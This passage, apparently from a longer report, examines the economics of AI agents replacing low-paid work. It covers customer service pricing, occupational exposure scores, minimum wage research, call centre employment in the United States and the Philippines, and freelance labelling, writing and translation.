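The buyer must also check replies, pay for mistakes and maintain the information the agent uses. If these cost 45 cents per attempt, as in the earlier example, they add $7.50 to each figure in the six-minute column. The break-even wage is then $17.40 at Fin's price and $27.50 at Salesforce's. An American customer service representative earns $22.40 an hour on average and costs roughly $32 with taxes and benefits. Both products would therefore save money on six-minute queries if they replaced that worker,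 but not if they replaced one who costs $5 an hour.

Salesforce says that Fin resolves 76% of queries on average, a figure repeated by the software vendor Macha. This figure is hard to use directly as s in the formula, because some customers who ask for no more help have given up. The company pays 99 cents for each of them and may also lose their business. Counting them as successes makes s look higher and hides part of e.

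### Will resolved queries get more expensive?

In January 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that generative AI's cost per resolution would exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. Its reasons were that data centres are getting more expensive, AI companies will stop subsidising their customers to make a profit, and AI agents will take on harder queries that use more tokens and need expensive staff to support them. Emily Potosky, a research director at Gartner, told CX Dive that companies used to replace expensive people with cheaper technology and are now doing the reverse.

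So far there is little evidence of a rise in the price of a simple query. Fin's price has stayed at 99 cents since its launch in 2023, according to My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*. Featurebase's *How Much Does Intercom's Fin AI Cost?* advertises a competing agent at half the price per resolution. My AskAI and Featurebase both compete with Fin, but Fin's list price is easy to confirm. Mitchell counts more than 650 companies that sell conversational AI for sales and service. With so many sellers, and with the price of a given level of ability falling roughly 13-fold a year, a company that tripled its price for the same queries would probably lose customers.

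The steady price also weakens the opposite forecast, that customer service will become almost free. The tokens needed for a given answer have become many times cheaper since 2023, but buyers of Fin still pay a list price of 99 cents. The savings may have gone into better models, engineering or profit. A company that buys its agent from a vendor pays the vendor's price, so cheaper tokens don't save it money, at least until competition brings the two prices closer together.

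Gartner could still be right that the average cost per resolution will reach $3, even if every type of query gets cheaper, if agents begin to settle insurance disputes as well as track parcels. A higher average wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the saving depends on how much work each resolution replaces. Paying $3 to replace six minutes of work is a bad deal, equivalent to $30 an hour, but if it replaces half an hour, the fee is equivalent to only $6 an hour.

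Gartner also predicts that by 2028, people will handle 30% more queries because of laws guaranteeing customers access to a person. Customers who insist on a person lower the AI agent's success rate, however good the software is.

### The computer vision study

The best-known attempt to compare the costs of people and AI across a whole economy predates today's agents. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that involve looking at something, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans, and asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, and compared this with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

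"Beyond AI Exposure" (2024) estimates that businesses would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23% of the pay that goes to work computer vision could do. For example, a bakery might have five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks could save about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would cost. The paper's main estimates put that cost at $1.765 million for engineering, plus about $243,000 a year for maintenance.

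These engineering costs are the F in the break-even formula, and a bakery spreads them over very few tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do each task for the entire US economy, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share for individual firms would rise to 49%. Some tasks wouldn't be worth automating even with a $1,000 system, particularly those that low-paid workers do for a small part of the day in small firms.

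*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, models firms that can choose how accurate their system should be. A less accurate system is cheaper but leaves more work to people. The cost of improving accuracy rises steeply as the system becomes more accurate. In the model, a small system that sorts images into two classes saves 80% of the labour and a medium-sized one saves 91%. With 500 classes, the figures are 35% and 75%.

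Many firms do best with a system that automates only part of the work. When each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, and most of that comes from systems that leave some of the work to people. When all the firms in an industry group share a system, the share is 96.7%.

The biggest change since 2024 is that many customers now share the cost of a model. In both studies, someone has to train a model for each task. A company that buys an agent today uses a general model that thousands of other customers also pay for, and Fin advertises set-up in under an hour. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of how much office work is worth handing to agents now. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models carry over to new tasks more easily than vision models, and that the economics would change if firms could use general models without further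 training.

Some costs stay with the firm. A general model doesn't come with a company's refund rules or a list of which spare parts fit which customers' machines, so the firm has to pay someone to supply that information and test the results. That cost may still be too high for a small office with a few hundred varied tasks a year.

### Do minimum wages speed up automation?

A higher minimum wage can make it profitable to replace workers with an agent. In the customer service example, where the break-even wage is $12.50, an employer would lose 30 cents an hour by replacing workers who cost $12. If a new minimum raises their cost to $13.50, replacing them saves 60 cents an hour. If the break-even wage has dropped to $8, replacing them saves money both before and after the increase, and the new minimum affects only how much.

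The effect may be hard to reverse, because once an employer has paid to set up the agent, that cost no longer counts in the decision to keep it. Without the 20 cents for set-up, the example's break-even wage is $9.17. Cutting the minimum wage back to its old level would leave workers at $12, so the agent would still be cheaper.

Most economic research on this question is about older machines. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found that when American states have higher minimum wages, low-skilled workers are less likely to hold jobs made up of routine, automatable tasks, according to Newsday. People in such jobs were also more likely to become unemployed, although some of this may be because they changed jobs more often. The study measures employment rather than the use of machines, so it can't rule out that employers cut routine work for another reason.

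Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan (2019), in *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs*, found that minimum wage increases reduced low-wage employment in routine work that is mainly mental, such as a cashier's, but not in routine manual work. Growth in other low-wage jobs made up for most of the loss. Of the older results, this is the closest to the case of AI agents, which also take over mental tasks.

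*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, measures robot adoption directly. It links records of robot imports to US census data on factories from 1992 to 2021 and compares similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. If 100 in every 10,000 factories would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would do so. This is evidence of a real effect, but a small one in absolute terms, because few factories adopt robots.

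After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large manufacturers became more likely to import robots, though there was no significant effect overall. In the United States, after large increases in state minimum wages, workplaces raised their spending on information technology by about 22% of the previous average, relative to workplaces across the state border, and cut employment only slightly. Firms can buy software to help their staff as well as to replace them, so higher spending doesn't prove that they replaced workers.

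In April 2024, California set a much higher minimum wage of $20 an hour, about 77% of the state's median, for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 US locations. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) found that pay rose by roughly 7%. For each 1% rise in pay, its estimates of the change in employment range from a 0.29% fall to a 0.26% gain, which implies an overall change between a loss of about 2% and a gain of about 2%. This suggests that machines did not rapidly replace workers, though restaurants could have installed ordering screens and moved the cashiers to the kitchen.

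Workers also left these jobs much less often. The rate at which they left fell by 1.7% to 4.2% for each 1% rise in pay, or by 12% to 29% for a 7% rise. The restaurants therefore had fewer people to recruit and train, so the cost of an hour of labour rose by less than pay did. Putting only the new wage into the break-even formula would overstate the incentive to automate.

The minimum wage probably matters less for AI agents than for kiosks. Most American workers who earn close to it do work that software agents can't do, and the average office clerk earns more than even California's fast-food minimum.

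## Which low-paid jobs are exposed first?

A low break-even wage matters only for work that an agent can do. Most researchers start looking for that work in O*NET, the US Labor Department database that Wang and colleagues also used. It divides about 800 occupations into tasks, usually 20 to 30 for each. Researchers then calculate either a theoretical exposure score, by judging which tasks AI could do, or an observed one, by counting the tasks people already use it for.

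### Scoring a clerk's job

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known theoretical exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They gave a task 1 point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if the model would need extra software to do so, and none otherwise.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured occupations' observed exposure using records of what people do with the company's model, Claude. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues judged that a model could speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use. It gets full weight where Claude does the whole task and half weight where Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

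A general office clerk might spend 40% of the week on records, 30% on the phone and 30% on the post and visitors. A model could enter the records by itself (1 point), would need speech software to answer the phone (half a point), and couldn't sort the post or greet anyone (0 points). The theoretical score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 55%. If the usage data contain plenty of automated data entry but hardly any phone calls, the observed score is 40%. If clerks only use Claude to help them enter data, it is 20%.

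The real scores for office clerks are close to these. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives them a theoretical score of 50%, based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Their observed score is 45% in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo that lists Anthropic's scores for 321 occupations and uses them to study pay.

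### How far do the measures disagree?

For some other clerical jobs, the theoretical and observed scores differ widely. The job counts and theoretical scores in the table come from Manning and Aguirre, and the observed scores come from Edlich and Slok.

| Occupation | Jobs | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 45% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 1.7 million | 59% | 45% |
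| Receptionists and information clerks | 965,000 | 58% | 43% |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 36% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 229,000 | 54% | 15% |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 170,000 | 58% | 10% |
| Eligibility interviewers, government programmes | 156,000 | 59% | 6% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 157,000 | 50% | 5% |

Payroll clerks check timesheets, which an agent might do for a few dollars, yet their observed exposure is a tenth of what their theoretical score would suggest. Massenkoff and McCrory give several reasons why use lags behind ability, including legal limits, specialised software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic's records show no sign of Claude doing it. Payroll departments may also be using another company's agent, which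 Anthropic can't see.

Edlich and Slok compared five measures across occupations, including the two above. Of the other three, one by Edward Felten and colleagues links types of AI to the human abilities that jobs require. Another, by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, compares the wording of job descriptions with AI skills. The third, by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, draws on the use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Two measures that rose and fell together perfectly would have a correlation of 1.

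| Measure | Correlation with Anthropic's | Correlation with Eloundou's |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou (task ratings) | 0.65 | – |
| Eisfeldt (job descriptions) | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Felten (abilities) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Tomlinson (Copilot use) | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The theoretical measures agree well with one another, but the two measures of actual use do not. Their correlation is 0.55, so the Copilot scores account for only about 30% of the variation in the Claude scores (0.55 squared), and a job's observed exposure depends a lot on whose customers the researchers observe. Even the 0.65 correlation between Anthropic's and Eloundou's measures is partly automatic, because Anthropic's leaves out any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated zero.

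Slok (2026) writes that exposure measures agree about hairdressers and dancers but "disagree wildly" about telemarketers and tax preparers. Apollo's averages show a smaller contrast. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical spread between measures is 0.25 for highly exposed occupations and 0.21 for the rest.

Scores for the same occupation can still differ widely. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Dodini and Smith use a measure based on Claude records and find that AI can automate nearly 5% of a medical records technician's tasks. The Apollo paper's score for medical records specialists, also based on Claude records, is 67%. The two scores probably come from different versions of the data or different rules for what counts as automated. A score for one occupation is therefore weak evidence about that occupation. The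 gap between desk work and physical work is much more reliable because it shows up whichever measure one uses.

### Why exposed workers earn more on average

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next at 70%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations with no measurable exposure, such as cooks, dishwashers and bartenders. Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than this unexposed group. They were also 16 percentage points more likely to be women and nearly four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

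That is compatible with the worry about low-paid workers, because the comparison is with people who cook and wash dishes. A clerk can earn much more than they do and still earn less than the median. The most exposed quarter also includes both clerks and better-paid programmers and financial analysts, who raise its average salary.

Only 11 of the occupations in the Apollo paper meet a stricter cut-off, an observed score of at least 50%, and together they employ 3.7% of the workforce. Nearly half of those workers are customer service representatives. So although most highly exposed occupations may be well paid, the largest group of highly exposed workers has a job that pays slightly less than the national median.

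The scores also probably understate what AI can do today, because agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could when the data were collected. Massenkoff and McCrory used records from August and November 2025, and the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues reflect what models could do in early 2023.

### Three kinds of low-paid work

Low-paid and modestly paid work falls into three groups, each exposed to a different kind of machine. The table covers the largest occupations in each group, with the job counts and pay given earlier. The shares of women are for full-time workers in 2025 and come from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR 2026). For comparison, women hold 47% of all American jobs, according to BLS's *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

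| Group | Largest occupations | Jobs | Mean hourly pay | Observed exposure | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical and telephone | Customer service representatives, office clerks | 5.1 million | $22.36 | 70% and 45% | 83% of bookkeeping clerks |
| Counter | Fast food workers, cashiers | 7.0 million | $15.68 | 8% for cashiers | 67% of cashiers |
| Physical | Care aides, stockers, hand labourers | 10.1 million | $18.69 | None for cooks and dishwashers | 84% of maids and housekeeping cleaners |

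The clerical group is exposed to software agents first, and it is the best paid of the three. Adding secretaries, receptionists and medical secretaries would bring it to about 8.6 million jobs. Data entry keyers make up only 0.14% of the workforce. People paid per item for simple online tasks also belong in this group, but these counts leave them out.

Cashiers and order-takers, the only group that is low-paid on average, are at little risk from an agent that works in a browser, but other machines can take over parts of their jobs. At a self-checkout, customers scan their own shopping. A screen or voice system can take drive-through orders, though someone still has to cook the food and hand it over. How many jobs this removes depends on how the restaurant divides its work. A restaurant where one of six lunchtime workers only takes orders can manage with five, but one run by two people who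 both take orders between other tasks probably still needs both.

Exposure scores based on language models miss most of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashiers to fall by 9.9% between 2024 and 2034, according to figures compiled by the pay site Wagedex, but expects only a 5.5% fall for customer service representatives, whose observed exposure is almost nine times as high. Such forecasts deserve some scepticism because, as Massenkoff and McCrory point out, the bureau's past projections got the direction right but were hardly better than extending existing trends.

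In the physical group, care and cleaning employ mostly women, while men are far more likely than women to work in transport and warehouses. In the same projections, stocker jobs grow by 8.5% and janitor jobs by 2%.

### How long will physical work stay apart?

The cost of a robot includes motors, repairs and supervision as well as tokens, so cheaper language models do little to reduce it. Suppose a robot that can do a stocker's job costs $60,000, lasts three years and needs $10,000 a year for repairs and supervision, for a total of $30,000 a year. (These are round numbers for illustration, not any maker's prices.) If it works as fast as a person for 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time shift, its work costs $15 an hour, less than the $19 a stocker earns. If it works half as fast, the work a person does in an hour costs $30.

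A warehouse could bring the slow robot's cost back down to $15 an hour by running it for two shifts, but a private home can't use a robot for that many hours. If a care aide visits a client for two hours a day, a robot kept in that home would replace 730 hours of work a year and cost about $41 for each hour, while aides earn an average of $17.37. Homes also differ from one another far more than warehouse aisles do, which makes the robot's job harder.

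Robots have spread slowly even in factories, which suit them better than most workplaces. Physical work will therefore probably change little for some years after agents have become common in offices, with care the last to change. But warehouse workers are less protected than the physical nature of their work suggests, because if the robot's total cost fell by two-thirds, even the slow robot would do a stocker's work for $10 an hour on a single shift.

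### Clerical work around the world

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, also found clerical work the most exposed when it scored jobs worldwide in 2025. Its index uses nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments (Harrington, *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*). About a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*).

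In high-income countries, 34% of jobs have some exposure. In those countries, the highest exposure category includes 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men (Nairametrics, 2025). In 2026, the ILO found that 16% of female-dominated occupations are in the most exposed categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones.

Judging by these figures, the exposure of clerical work in rich countries roughly affects women more than low-paid workers as a group. But most of the lowest-paid women work in cleaning, care and shops, where exposure is low.

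### Who would struggle to find other work?

Two workers with the same exposure can have very different prospects if they lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 American occupations on how well their workers could cope with changing jobs. They weighted four factors equally: workers' savings, how far their skills carry over to other jobs (especially growing ones), the number of jobs nearby, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

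Office clerks and financial analysts both have a theoretical exposure of 50%, but the analysts rank at the 99th percentile for ability to cope and the clerks at the 22nd. Across all occupations, exposure and ability to cope have a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations above the median for ability to cope.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are both highly exposed to AI and in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt to losing their jobs. About 86% of them are women. Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up more than four-fifths of the group. All three occupations also have fairly high observed exposure, so the finding doesn't depend on theoretical scores alone.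 Customer service representatives aren't in the group.

The group makes up a somewhat larger share of jobs in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The differences are small, with the share between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten local labour markets.

The index is probably too optimistic for a case in which agents spread quickly, because most of the research behind it followed people who lost their jobs in isolated layoffs. A secretary dismissed by a university can apply to the state government, but that won't help if the state government is replacing secretaries too. Manning and Aguirre also note that displaced clerks could move into childcare in large numbers and change the prospects of people already working there, much as the clerks in the workforce of 100 pushed down cleaners'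 pay.

### When does exposure mean replacement?

A theoretical score of 1 means only that a model could halve the time a task takes. As in the office of ten clerks, the employer can use the freed time to cut jobs or get more done. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* says that jobs will most likely change rather than disappear.

Earlier predictions of this kind have a poor record. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as at risk. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

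Job losses also depend on how the exposed tasks fit into a job. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a view from the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that when all the tasks in a job depend on each other, employment may fall only once AI has reached all of them. On that view, a receptionist who still has to be at the front desk keeps the job even if an agent does all the scheduling. This protection is weaker in a large office, where the employer can give the remaining tasks to fewer people.

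Observed exposure comes a little closer to measuring replacement, because it gives automated use double weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year growth forecasts provide weak evidence that this helps. An occupation's forecast growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for each extra 10 points of observed exposure, but the theoretical scores alone have no such relationship with the forecasts. The effect is small. At that rate, even the 70% score of customer service representatives corresponds to 4.2 points less growth over a decade.

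How people reach the model is probably a better clue. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that in just over half of conversations on its chat site, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with Claude. When companies connect their own software directly to the model, most of the use is automated. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the main tasks of customer service representatives increasingly appear in this company traffic, where no employee needs to type the question or read the answer.

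## What has happened in call centres and online piecework?

Customer service representatives are the largest group of highly exposed workers. Many are low-paid, though the average one isn't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts their median pay at $21.53 an hour in May 2025, but a tenth earned less than $15.27. In business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres, the median was $17.68. Companies also buy a lot of this work from people abroad, who earn far less.

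People paid per item to write, translate or label things online compete with AI even more directly, because a client can stop ordering from them without dismissing anyone.

### Support workers with an AI assistant

The best-known study of AI in customer service tested a tool that helps workers rather than replaces them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 people, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. From late 2020, an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, read their chats and suggested replies. Its developer had trained it to give more weight to chats by the company's best performers. Customers saw a suggestion only if the worker chose to send it.

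Workers got the assistant at different times, partly because only two trainers were available to introduce it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in workers' output after they got access with the change over the same months among workers without it. Before the assistant, workers resolved 1.97 queries an hour. Access raised that by 0.30, or 15%. Workers with access finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once, while the share of problems they solved barely changed.

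Productivity rose by about 30% among the least skilled and least experienced workers. With the assistant, workers two months into the job did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best workers gained little speed, and the quality of their chats slipped slightly. Some of the gain came from learning, because workers who had used the assistant stayed faster than before when it was out of service. The often-quoted figures of 14% and 34% come from a 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

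In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An AI assistant shortened weaker workers' chats and raised their customer ratings. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. This may be because these workers spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant.

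Neither experiment shows what happens to jobs, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay or hiring. But if 100 workers each become 15% more productive and the number of queries stays the same, 87 people can do the work. Industry estimates in the study suggest that 60% of contact centre staff leave each year, or about five in every 100 each month. A centre could therefore shrink from 100 workers to 87 in under three months just by not replacing staff who leave.

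### Chats that an AI agent handles itself

Alibaba has also run something closer to a test of replacing workers with AI, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, the company let an AI agent respond on its own to some customers of its shopping site, Taobao. It randomly assigned 302 support workers to supervise the agent alongside their other chats, while 345 worked without it. Supervisors could take over at any time, and monitoring software transferred chats that were going badly to them.

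Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent to attempt. The table covers the 11,069 chats it started and compares them with similar chats that a person handled throughout. Ratings are out of five.

| How the chat went | Share | Length | Rating | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | −65% | −0.86 | no clear change |
| Software handed it over because it was too difficult | 44.1% | +19% | no clear change | no clear change |
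| The supervisor stepped in | 12.3% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (weak evidence) |
| Software handed it over because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The agent finished 35% of a 5.8% slice of chats without help, which is about 2% of all chats. In those chats it seems to have solved problems about as well as people do, since customers came back no more often, but customers liked the service much less. When the agent failed, the chat usually took longer in total than if a person had handled it from the beginning. The average length of all chats in the experiment fell by only 3.2%.

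The 2% figure is more than two years old and is a poor guide to what agents can do today. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers queries by itself and passes on those it is likely to get wrong. Fin's advertised resolution rate of 76% suggests a large improvement, even if some of the customers it counts gave up. The poor ratings may be harder to fix than the failures, because customers gave them even when the agent had probably solved the problem.

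### Companies that cut staff, and some that rehired

In September 2025, Salesforce's chief executive said the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI was doing the work of 700 support workers.

Such announcements can be misleading about where the work went. About six months before its claim, Klarna had moved 750 customer service roles to outsourcing companies, according to *Klarna's Quiet Second Leg* by Outsource Accelerator, a trade site for the outsourcing industry. The site has a reason to stress this, but anyone who counted only Klarna's own staff would have mistaken the outsourced jobs for jobs replaced by AI. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality,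 and that the company would recruit people for customer service again.

In a Gartner survey of 275 heads of customer service, 21% said their organisation had reduced staff because of AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*). Those organisations cut their customer service staff by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. If all the surveyed organisations were the same size, the cuts would come to 3.5% of their combined customer service workforce.

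Seven percent of companies had rehired staff after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Half of the 21% that made such cuts is about 10%, so the prediction is plausible, though some of the 7% may have made their original cuts for other reasons. Companies that rehired may also not have restored every job.

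Far more organisations, 45%, had frozen hiring. Only 20% used forced reductions, so a count of announced layoffs would miss much of the adjustment.

### Employment at home and offshore

The United States had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a drop of 4.8%, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a further fall of only 141,800 over the whole decade to 2035. Either the recent decline will slow sharply or the forecast is much too optimistic. (The survey behind the one-year figure pools three years of responses, so it dates changes only roughly.)

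The contact centre industry in the Philippines grew to 1.68 million workers (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). It added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*). The wider outsourcing industry, which includes IT and back-office work, employs about 1.9 million people.

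Its trade association no longer expects that growth to last. In July 2026, it cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range would be a small fall from current employment. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that layoffs in the Philippines are hard to see, because employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Former employees accuse one outsourcing company, TTEC, of doing this to at least 1,500 people. That is under 0.1% of the industry's workforce, so it would take dozens of such cases to cancel a year's growth.

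The evidence for India is much weaker. Torsten Slok, an economist who co-wrote Apollo's exposure study, argues that AI can't be displacing many office workers there because national unemployment fell from about 7% in 2021 to 6% in July 2026. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and call centres employ so few of India's workers that they could lose a large share of their staff without changing the national rate much.

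Call centre employment is shrinking worldwide. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarterly falls. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move with other office employment, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing.

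The growth in the Philippines is compatible with a global decline. The research firm Cavell counts 15.3 million contact centre workers worldwide (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). A 5.3% fall would be about 800,000 jobs, and the 60,000 new ones in the Philippines would offset less than a tenth of it. Cavell forecasts growth to 16.8 million workers by 2029, and estimates that there would be another 1.9 million jobs without automation. If Revelio Labs is right that employment fell over the past two years, it would have to start growing soon for that forecast to come true.

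### Why is offshore employment still growing?

Slok's explanation is that AI has made customer service cheaper, so companies buy more of it. He calls this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. This protects jobs only if demand rises enough. If AI agents resolve half of all queries, the total number must double for people to have as many to answer as before. Cheaper service may well have created some extra demand, but the worldwide fall in headcount suggests it hasn't been enough.

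Another possibility is that companies are moving work from high-wage countries to low-wage ones. Rogelberg reports that call centre workers earn $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, against about $2,866 in the United States. This probably explains part of the Philippine growth, but not most of the American decline. Even if every new Philippine job in 2025 had come from the United States, those jobs would account for less than half of the 130,180 lost there in roughly the same period. Some of the rest may have moved to other countries.

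Low offshore costs also make these workers harder for AI agents to undercut. The Philippine industry earned about $40 billion in 2025 and employed 1.9 million workers, which comes to $21,000 per worker, or roughly $10 an hour for full-time work. Fin charges about the same to handle ten six-minute queries, an hour's work for a person, before the cost of any checking. A company that already uses a Philippine call centre may therefore save little by switching to an AI agent, whereas one with American staff can save money by automating or by moving the work abroad. This fits Revelio Labs' finding that the decline began in rich countries.

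People also still handle the harder queries. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* says companies need fewer entry-level staff but more people who can handle complex cases. AI agents tend to resolve the quick queries, so job losses are smaller than you would expect from the share of queries they resolve, but keeping the harder queries can't by itself make employment grow.

Slow adoption is probably a bigger reason for the growth offshore. Nearly four-fifths of the organisations in Gartner's survey had made no staff cuts because of AI. If slow adoption is the main reason, that growth will fade as more companies adopt agents and the agents get cheaper.

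The relocation of work and slow adoption fit the figures better than Slok's account, though no study has separated these explanations. A future decline in the Philippines wouldn't show which explanation is right, because restrictions on offshore call centres that American politicians are considering could also cause one. The Straits Times points out that the old employment target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so part of the downgrade corrects an unrealistic plan.

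### Labelling text for a few cents

Before ChatGPT, researchers and companies often paid people on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk a few cents per label to classify short texts, for example by topic or by whether the writer supports a policy. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT classify tweets and news articles that trained assistants had already labelled. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost.

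Crowd workers soon used the same tools themselves. Later in 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts and estimated that a third or more of them had used a language model. Clients who paid for human judgement might therefore get a model's answer, which gave them another reason to stop buying this work. It is hard to say how much paid labelling has disappeared since then, because official earnings surveys leave out these workers.

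On the freelance site Upwork, data entry and transcription fell from about 1.4% of job postings in the first half of 2025 to 1.1% a year later, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026).

### Freelance writing, translation and design

Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared how people use ChatGPT with the jobs clients post on Upwork. Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled and 1.3% of Upwork postings. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, content writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Over the next year, their share of all postings fell by almost another third. Graphic design held up much better, at about 10.5% of postings, and video and animation grew.

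In 43 of 63 kinds of work, shares on Upwork changed as one would expect if clients were replacing freelancers with ChatGPT, falling for work that was relatively common among ChatGPT requests and rising for work that was relatively rare. The other 20 did the opposite, including web development, which lost more share in the latest year than any other category although few people ask ChatGPT for it. Programmers may be using other AI tools. The comparison can't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these changes. It also measures mainly shares of postings, so a category can lose share without losing any jobs.

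Earlier studies did more to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing exposed freelancers or postings with less exposed ones before and after its release. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two of them, by Demirci and colleagues and by Teutloff and colleagues. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which used freelancers' work histories on Upwork. The translation study, *AI and Jobs* (2023), matched translators with similar freelancers in construction design.

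| Study | Work | Change relative to less exposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues, 2025 | Writing and coding | 21% fewer postings |
| Demirci and colleagues, 2025 | Image creation | 17% fewer postings |
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024 | Writing | 2% fewer jobs a month, 5% lower monthly earnings |
| *AI and Jobs*, 2023 | Translation | 29.7% lower earnings from translation |

The estimated losses in earnings differ so much partly because the studies measure different things. A translator who switches to editing loses translation income but may keep most of their total earnings. The estimates also depend on which freelancers a study includes. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found smaller average losses when it added people with no earlier earnings, who make up most registered freelancers and had no income to lose.

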